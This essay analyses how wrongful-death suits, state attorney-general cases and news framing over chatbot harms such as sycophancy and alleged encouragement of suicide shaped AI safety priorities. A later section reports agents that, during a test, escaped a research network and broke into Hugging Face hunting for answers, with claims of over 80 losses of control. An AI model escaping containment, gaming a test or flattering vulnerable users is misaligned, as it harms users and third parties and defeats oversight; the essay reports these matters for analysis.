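# How Lawsuits and News Stories About Everyday AI Harms Affect AI Safety Priorities

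## The cases, the communities and the question

Everyday AI harm, also called mundane AI harm, is injury from the ordinary use of an AI product that is already on the market. The best-known examples involve chatbots that, over weeks of messages, allegedly reinforced a user's delusions, deepened an emotional dependence or encouraged self-harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death, an irreversible loss of human control, or extinction. Much of the safety work at the leading AI companies began as an effort to address catastrophic risk. But bereaved families have been suing those companies over everyday harm since October 2024, and US state attorneys general joined them in 2026. How far have the suits, and the news stories about them, changed AI safety priorities?

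Most of what the public knows about the individual cases comes from complaints, in which plaintiffs set out their side before anyone has tested it. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) surveyed federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general up to 25 October 2026 and found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

### The cases since 2024

Many of the complaints are about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user even when that means being inaccurate or acting against the user's interests. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of chatbot answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so training can reward flattery. If a user writes that the printer is spying on him, a sycophantic chatbot agrees. Journalists call the delusional or manic episodes linked to long chatbot conversations "AI psychosis",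 but the term is not a diagnosis.

The main cases, in order:

- October 2024: Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people converse with invented characters, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, with no admission of liability in the filings, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).
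- 26 August 2025: The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide.
- November 2025: Seven more suits against OpenAI reached California courts. One concerns the suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, and the law firm McGuireWoods, in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), dates it to 6 November. Relatives of people who had died brought four of the seven, and living users brought the other three.
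- December 2025: The estate of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 11 December, alleging that ChatGPT fed the paranoid delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, before he killed her and himself. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, described it as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court on 29 December over his suicide.
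- 3 February 2026: A San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, so that one court would manage them together. They became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.
- March 2026: A father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life.
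- June 2026: Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law.
- 14 October 2026: The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints, whose main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety.
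- 23 October 2026: Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*.
- 16 November 2026: California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for an attack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

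The autumn suits no longer fit the label "everyday harm" very well. The eight states complain of sycophancy, delusions, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data, but as Bernard and Hendrix describe, they also complain of "rogue" agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own and act against the user's intention. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. California's suit is even closer to the fear of losing control of AI. Counting all eleven state suits as a response to chatbot suicides would therefore overstate the effect of the suicides.

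### No verdict so far

The ruling in Garcia's case is still the fullest on these questions. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit. She let the remaining claims proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side can force the other to hand over documents and testimony. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech, barred the whole case. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Google strongly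 disagreed with the decision and that Character.AI pointed to its existing safety features.

On 15 October 2026, Garcia dismissed that case "with prejudice", meaning that she cannot bring it again, so it will not show whether Conway's provisional answers would have held up. Moen found that three other family suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket.

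So the next answers will probably come from San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy then halted all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. The proceeding has since grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an unsigned local report in The San Francisco Focal. The newest plaintiffs include a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which strict product liability rules would not cover.

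Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. In April 2026 a judge declined to pause that suit in favour of the state proceedings, Daily Journal (2026) reported, so a federal court may reach some of the same questions first. No chatbot-injury case appears to have reached a jury by the start of December 2026, and it is unclear when the first trial will begin. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

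### Two communities and the quarrel of 2023

The lawsuits became part of an older argument between two communities. The present-harm community consists of researchers, lawyers and advocates whose first concern is the damage AI systems are doing now. Members of the catastrophic-risk community worry most about large-scale disaster from more capable AI. Some people belong to both, and neither is as organised as the word "community" suggests.

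The two communities argued publicly in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

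On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Four weeks later the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased decisions and surveillance.

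Emotional dependence on chatbots was at most a side issue in that exchange, and the later lawsuits didn't exactly fit either side's view. They concern identifiable people who have already been harmed, which is where the *Nature* editors wanted attention, but one of the defendants, Altman, had signed the extinction statement. The lawyers mostly come from the present-harm side. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021 over social media's effects on young people, and the Tech Justice Law Project filed Garcia's suit and petitioned for coordination in San Francisco. In their memorandum to the Superior Court of California, they describe their aim as applying traditional product-liability law to technology companies.

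### Framing and agenda-setting

Two ideas from the study of news help to explain how a case can affect people who have no part in it. One is framing, which means selecting some aspects of an event to suggest what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. The two sides in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death frame it differently. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. In its November 2025 court filing, OpenAI presented the death as the end of a long illness. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that Raine had shown risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson's account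 implies a need for restraints on the company, while OpenAI's implies a need for better care for people at risk.

Agenda-setting is how some problems, and not others, get the attention of the public, officials or companies. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in a 1972 study of undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The voters' ranking of the important issues closely followed the amount of news coverage each had received. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a current example in the US Congress, where claims that chatbots reinforce delusions or push people towards suicide are among the few technology issues that alarm both parties. It reported that the growing number of lawsuits could increase the pressure for federal safety standards.

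A news story can put an issue on the agenda without settling how it is framed. Legislators who agree that chatbots deserve a hearing may disagree about whether the problem is child protection, a reckless company or a technology its makers cannot reliably control. Each framing leads to a different law, and only the last bears directly on catastrophic risk. Judges also narrow the choice of framing. In an Oakland jury trial in April 2026, a federal judge barred an expert witness from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The case involved OpenAI but no injured chatbot user.

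### Three outcomes, and why influence is hard to prove

"AI safety priorities" covers at least three things that the cases might have changed. The first is company investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power that a firm puts into each kind of safety work. The second is regulatory attention, which shows up in bills, investigations and lawsuits by public officials. The third is relations between the two communities, which could have improved if the cases gave them a common cause, or worsened if each came to see the other as a rival for attention.

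A change in one of these areas need not change the others. A company could hire psychologists to improve its handling of suicidal users without taking anyone off its tests for dangerous capabilities, and a legislature could pass a child-safety law without changing its approach to catastrophic risk. Crowding out, in which one concern takes attention, money or staff that another would have received, therefore has to be shown separately in each area.

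Any influence is hard to demonstrate because so much changed at once. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits were mounting at the time, but Nolan notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was also investigating how chatbots affect children. The lawsuits, the investigation, bad publicity or a wish to get ahead of new laws could each explain the decision.

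The order of events sometimes rules out an explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5, with changes meant to reduce sycophancy, on 7 August 2025, nineteen days before the Raines sued. Their suit cannot have prompted those changes, though earlier news stories or Garcia's case might have. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that on the day the Raines filed, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. The timing makes it likely that the suit affected when the post appeared, but it is much weaker evidence of when the work behind the post began.

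Character Technologies, one of the defendants, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). News reports emphasized different causes. The headline of CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* puts legal trouble first, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company, with more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs. Both may be right, but an outsider cannot say how much each contributed without the company's accounts.

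The state suits also have mixed origins. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a settlement between the states and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in August 2026 may have made the attorneys general more eager to sue, and many of the claims against OpenAI resemble the ones against Meta. By October the states could also draw on the Hugging Face break-in and several whistleblowers.

Dates alone seldom settle such questions. Internal documents in which managers explain a change are much stronger evidence, and discovery can bring them out, although a settlement may keep them from the public. If companies that had not been sued made the same changes in the same months, the lawsuits were probably not the main cause, unless those companies feared being sued next.

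## How a complaint turns an AI harm into a company's choice

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, which are not neutral accounts. Lawyers have to fit the facts to a legal claim, and under product liability law only certain explanations of a harm can support one.

To win a product liability case, a plaintiff must show that the thing was a product, that it had a defect or lacked a warning, and that the defect or missing warning caused someone foreseeable harm. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker's design made the product unreasonably dangerous. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Showing that a chatbot behaved strangely is not enough for either claim, because the plaintiff's lawyers must also show that its designer could have acted differently.

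Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product however careful it was. But one of California's two tests for a design defect weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the natural way to win on that test is to point to a safer design that the company passed over. The other test is based on what an ordinary consumer would expect. Negligence claims depend on what a reasonable company would have done. Punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, and a conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice. So the more a family asks for, the more it needs to show that someone made a decision knowing the danger.

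### The Raine complaint, element by element

In their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than "a glitch or unforeseen edge case".

The complaints assert that ChatGPT is a product with little argument. This is risky because courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

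The Raines allege three defects in GPT-4o, the model their son used. They say OpenAI gave it conflicting instructions, telling it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. They also say that it did not end conversations about suicide, and that several features encouraged dependence, including a memory for personal details that was on by default, humanlike expressions of empathy, and flattery.

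The lawyers use copyright to argue that a safer design was available. They write that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a whole copyrighted book, so OpenAI could have made it stop just as firmly when a boy talked about killing himself. The comparison is effective but slightly too simple, because ending a conversation with a suicidal person may leave him alone, whereas refusing to reproduce a book does the user almost no harm.

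The evidence that OpenAI intended users to become dependent is weaker. The lawyers infer intent from the features and from the rise in the company's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. They also quote OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That sounds like an oversight, and a jury could take it as proof of carelessness but still reject the charge of deliberate manipulation.

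The Raines argue that the harm was foreseeable, citing OpenAI's own moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other dangers. They allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that the pace rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They also allege that by March he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day and that its memory included his age, 16.

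If OpenAI's systems recorded all this at the time, the company will struggle to call the danger unforeseeable. But the lawyers were writing before discovery, and they do not explain in that passage how they obtained the scores. The scores may come from OpenAI's records, or someone may have run the chats through the same software after Adam's death, which would show only what the company could have noticed. The total of 377 flags also makes the signal look stronger than it was, since only 181 carried more than 50% confidence and only 23 carried more than 90%. A photograph that Adam sent on his last night scored zero, which supports the claim that the safeguards were defective but weakens the claim that OpenAI's systems detected the crisis in advance.

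The Raines treat the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as the decisive moment. They allege that Altman moved it forward to beat a Google event by one day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. The evidence their lawyers cite includes criticism of the process from OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. It also includes the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of far more capable AI. It isn't clear that more testing time would have helped Adam, since tests for catastrophic capabilities need not include months of conversation with a depressed teenager.

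When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published test scores for the older GPT-4o. In a category covering self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had scored 100% when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions, although it had built a product for long conversations.

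The parents allege that nobody warned them about the risk of dependence, and that with a warning they could have prevented or supervised their son's use of ChatGPT. They call the defects a "substantial factor" in his death, which is California's usual standard for causation and does not require ChatGPT to have been the only cause. They argue that a reasonable company would have tested the model fully, checked ages, given parents controls and made ChatGPT stop conversations about self-harm. They therefore want a court to order safeguards as well as damages.

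In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Raines shifted from accusing OpenAI of haste towards accusing it of intent, alleging that it deliberately dismantled its safeguards. From 2022, they write, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, the company replaced them with rules under which the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section urging care.

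The rules they quote can be read more charitably. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is not clearly the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines take it to be. The 2024 rules also told ChatGPT to provide crisis resources and encourage users to seek support. Someone who feared that a flat refusal would abandon a person in distress might have written the same rules. Internal emails from those months could show which motive was real.

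The Raine complaint's sentence about a glitch also appears almost word for word in the *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) of Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, and in Allan Brooks's complaint of the same title (2025). Both men are living users, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the Raine suit, published both documents. The repeated sentence is mainly evidence of shared lawyers. It also makes separate histories look like a pattern, and there may well be one.

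### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI contested these elements in its answer of 25 November 2025. It blamed any harm at least partly on Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. "Unforeseeable" matters most because the Raines must show that their son used the product in a way OpenAI could reasonably have expected.

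OpenAI accused Adam Raine of breaking its terms of use by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo. The argument resembles the tobacco industry's old defence that smokers had made a personal choice. Edelson replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025).

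To dispute causation, OpenAI pointed to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and to messages in which he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The Raines themselves quote a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They treat his vulnerability as the reason ChatGPT needed better safeguards, while OpenAI treats it as the real cause of his death. Under the substantial-factor standard, both could be partly right. OpenAI's defence would be harder to use in some of the suits filed that November because, according to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

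OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help and the family's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide come from the same conversations, but neither shows how often ChatGPT answered safely when Adam was in danger. A jury would need to know that, and what ChatGPT wrote next. The Raines allege that it sometimes offered crisis resources and then continued the dangerous conversation, which would make both counts accurate.

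In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the Raine family had published "selective portions" of the chats. It filed the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Neither side gains much by arguing a third explanation, that OpenAI did not know how to make GPT-4o behave reliably over long conversations. OpenAI came close to saying this on the day the Raines sued, when it wrote in a post that parts of a model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In their amended complaint, the Raines present that post as an admission that OpenAI had concealed a known flaw. Plaintiffs can use an unsolved technical problem to argue that a company should not have sold the product.

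### What the Garcia ruling decided

Judge Conway's ruling in Megan Garcia's case shows that a lawsuit can advance on such a story before anyone produces evidence. When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a suit, as they did here, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) relies partly on an earlier Florida case about the ride-hailing app Lyft to decide when an app counts as a product. A man struck by a Lyft driver argued that the app's design had distracted the driver, and a state judge treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern any ideas expressed in it. Conway likewise separated the chatbot app from the ideas in it, which let Garcia sue over missing reporting tools and characters programmed with human mannerisms, as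 well as the missing age checks. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have hurt Garcia's son, but they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

She also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. On speech, she accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive information. But the company had relied mainly on comparisons with video games and social media, and in her view it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI model selects what to remove from a website.

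The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, attacked nearly all of this. He argued that words strung together are the definition of speech, and that the line between defects in an app and ideas in it is "illusory" because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. His argument is strong for flattery and simulated empathy, since a chatbot flatters only in words. A missing age check is easier to separate from what the chatbot writes, although Goldman thinks the First Amendment forbids governments from requiring one.

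Conway did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or caused Sewell Setzer's death, and she did not finally decide whether its output is protected speech. Goldman notes that Conway could not consider evidence of what Google or Character Technologies had fixed since Google employees first raised concerns. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The case settled before any higher court ruled, and Conway's reasoning does not bind the judge in San Francisco. News reports often left out these qualifications. On the day the Raines sued, Bloomberg Law reported that Conway had "rejected" the free-speech argument, when she had only declined to accept it at that stage.

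### What the news adds

In her 1989 article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a matter for policy once people see it as something that humans caused and can control. She sorted causal stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. In an accident, nobody did either. In an inadvertent harm, someone acted on purpose, perhaps carelessly, but did not intend the result, while in an intentional harm, they did. Accusers try to move the story towards intent, and the accused try to move it towards accident. The Raines' shift from alleging rushed testing to alleging dismantled safeguards closely follows this pattern.

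Shanto Iyengar, another political scientist, studied how the form of a news story affects whom viewers blame. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) distinguishes episodic framing, which presents an issue through a particular event or person, from thematic framing, which presents trends and general conditions. In his experiments with television news, people who watched episodic stories tended to hold individuals responsible for problems such as poverty, while those who watched thematic stories placed more responsibility on society and government. The effect varied by issue.

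A report about one boy and one chatbot is episodic. Going by Iyengar's results, readers might look for the cause in Adam or his family, which would suit OpenAI. The Raines' lawyers counter this by adding another individual, Sam Altman, to the story and attributing to him a decision made on a particular date. This plausibly shifts blame from the victim to the company, but that is a guess, since Iyengar's experiments did not test a story of this kind.

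Complaints also make reporting easy by supplying a named victim, quotable transcripts and a company to blame. American law generally protects journalists who report a court filing fairly and accurately, even if an allegation in it proves false. Bloomberg Law's first sentences on the Raine suit described ChatGPT as the teenager's "suicide coach", a phrase from one of the complaint's headings. Fortune used "allegedly" when it described the conversations, but reported the lawyers' counts of 213, 1,275 and 377 as facts. OpenAI replied three months later, with its best evidence under seal. Two articles cannot show how most outlets covered the case.

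Reporters quote the chatbot's words because they are shocking, but under the distinction Conway drew, those words are the part of the case least likely to count as a product defect. A family's strongest legal claim may concern something that isn't in the headlines, such as an age check.

### One attack, two stories

The shift from describing an accident to describing a company's choice also appears in a case where nobody died. KQED's account of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a story about losing control of AI, in which the models act on their own. They found an unknown flaw, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and then, by OpenAI's account, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test they were taking.

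In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the California Attorney General's lawyers hold OpenAI responsible for the attack. They argue that press reports and OpenAI's own statements had "evoked science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". Stone counts machines that run amok among accidental causes, along with the weather. The state instead calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed weeks of signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The Raines wrote of the predictable result of design choices, and California similarly writes of "the predictable result of an internal culture". Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters that he rejected the idea "that we can pass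 off the blame to machines", according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

The state also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Legally, this can be consistent with its claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact route to it. If OpenAI knew that its agents sometimes took destructive steps to finish a task, it could expect trouble without knowing which server they would break into. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which California notes go back nearly a decade, also help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

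California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, and is seeking civil penalties and a court order changing the company's practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Product liability would not have fit the case well, because the models were experimental and no customer was using them.

Describing the attack as a loss of control leaves out the people who chose the test, switched off the protections and were supposed to be watching, which can be convenient for the company. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That reply makes the attack sound like a hazard of the technology, but if every major lab had identified the challenge, OpenAI could have foreseen it.

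The negligence story does not explain why models taking a test searched another company's database for the answers, or whether a stronger testing environment would contain their successors. Ordinary security work and closer supervision should prevent a repeat if OpenAI was merely careless. But if capable models keep finding flaws that nobody knew about, careful companies will have such incidents too, and penalties for one careless company will not be enough.

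California alleges negligence, but it also warns about losing control of AI. Its lawyers write that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though they do not describe most of those incidents and accuse the company of withholding the details. They also quote current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state relies on the danger of rogue AI to make its case but does not accept it as an excuse for OpenAI. These positions are consistent, and they bring the language of catastrophic risk into a state court through a claim about corporate carelessness.

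Some reporters adopted the state's framing more than others. NPR's summary of *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) included the words "entirely foreseeable". CalMatters' headline, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), kept the rejected word "rogue" but put it in quotation marks. Wells used the word without quotation marks, in the phrase "rogue OpenAI agents".

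### Eight states and one deception claim

State officials had started turning the attack into a consumer issue months earlier. In the August *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), attorneys general told the company that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Iowa's attorney general, leading a 15-state coalition, accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls.

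Florida had already provided a model for a state suit in June, when it sued on ten counts that included strict liability, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The eight states that sued on 14 October relied mainly on claims of deception. A deception claim is based on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew or did, so it can cover harms with different causes. A chatbot that feeds a delusion, a company that collects children's data without proper consent and an agent that commits computer crimes are separate problems with separate remedies, but each contradicts a promise that the product is safe. The claim can also cover bad tax advice, which Bernard and Hendrix found among the states' examples.

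The states' list of allegedly misleading assurances is just as broad. It includes the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, its largely abandoned non-profit status, and an unfulfilled pledge to put more of its computing power into safety research. The Raines cite the same pledge. OpenAI made it to address catastrophic risk, through research on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, but it is now evidence in consumer cases about chatbots.

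This approach spares the states much of the difficulty of proving causation, because officials enforcing consumer-protection laws generally do not have to show that a particular person relied on a misleading statement or died because of it. The drawback is that OpenAI could cure the alleged deception by withdrawing its safety assurances and adding warnings, without changing its models. Iowa's separate count over the testing of autonomous agents addresses the company's conduct more directly.

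## The view that the lawsuits correct a neglect of present harms

Many people in the present-harm community think the lawsuits are correcting a mistake. They argue that talk of extinction drew money and political attention to events that may never happen, and that AI companies benefited from this while their products were already hurting people. Courts need a real victim before they can act, so on this view they have restored the right priorities. Few writers make all of these arguments, and some of the companies' fiercest critics don't mention extinction at all.

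### Who argues what

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is mainly about the scarcity of attention. Responding to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, they wrote that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and academics can study a limited number of risks, so making extinction a global priority would "divert attention and resources from current AI safety concerns". They compared extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, a real threat on which societies spend little because it is so unlikely. But they wanted research on existential risk to continue. They thought some of it would be useful soon, including work on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended, which is close to the later worry about sycophancy.

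Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on large language models, is harsher. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that she sees the extinction story as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. They attribute a similar argument to the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks companies use the subject to look responsible and so face less pressure over the harm they already cause. Richards and colleagues make no such accusation when they argue that attention is scarce, and one of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.

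Donors did fund work on the risk of extinction from AI. *Closing the Gap* (2026), by the blogger bradleclerc, traces this funding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, whose ideas the funder Open Philanthropy turned into a series of grants. That money might not otherwise have helped chatbot users, because donors who wanted to prevent extinction might have paid for pandemic research instead.

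Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, was a technical expert in both the Garcia and Raine cases. Carlton (2025), in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*, listed users who had spiralled after asking a chatbot to rate their looks, or had become delusional or manic. She argued that companies could already limit use, turn off humanlike features by default and direct people to human help, but chose not to because emotional attachment wins market share. She did not suggest that fear of extinction had distracted anyone from these harms.

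The Raines' lawyers don't suggest it either. They cite safety staff's criticism of the GPT-4o launch as evidence against OpenAI, so they treat the people who worried about catastrophe more as witnesses for the family than as rivals.

Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, thought a class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many, might be the only way to make chatbots safer. In Psychiatric Times' *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?* (2025), written with the lawyer Dov Grunschlag, he called individual suits, the kind most families have brought, a nuisance with trivial payouts and said that media shaming mostly produces "public relations reputation laundering". He said a class action had "tamed" the tobacco industry. However, the 1998 settlement that changed how American companies market cigarettes came from suits by state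 attorneys general, so October's state suits against OpenAI resemble it more than a class action would.

Grunschlag was also more cautious than Frances. He expected AI companies to object that every user's conversations and state of mind are different, which would make a single class hard to define. Asked whether class actions improve corporate behaviour, he said he had a sense that they did, "but it is just a sense". An April 2026 opinion article in Psychiatric Times was more optimistic about lawsuits of every kind, arguing that control of AI would come from legal liability "if it is to come at all".

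### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The claim that extinction talk caused the neglect is the one that critics have examined most closely. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstructed it from news articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, while arguing for self-regulation.
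3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in the future.

A further premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

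People who hold this view accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear of AI, and that a richer industry could pay for work on both kinds of harm. This seems right, as there is little evidence that people invested in AI companies because they thought AI might end the world.

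Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement as well as executives. They add that executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, and that tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. They concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation can draw attention away from current harms, but they don't think talk of extinction is the reason for such lobbying.

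Their answer about companies' public statements is weaker. They found little evidence that companies consistently talk about the future, and cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. But that allegation fits Gebru's account about as well as theirs, because a company can silence its staff about current problems while talking publicly about future ones.

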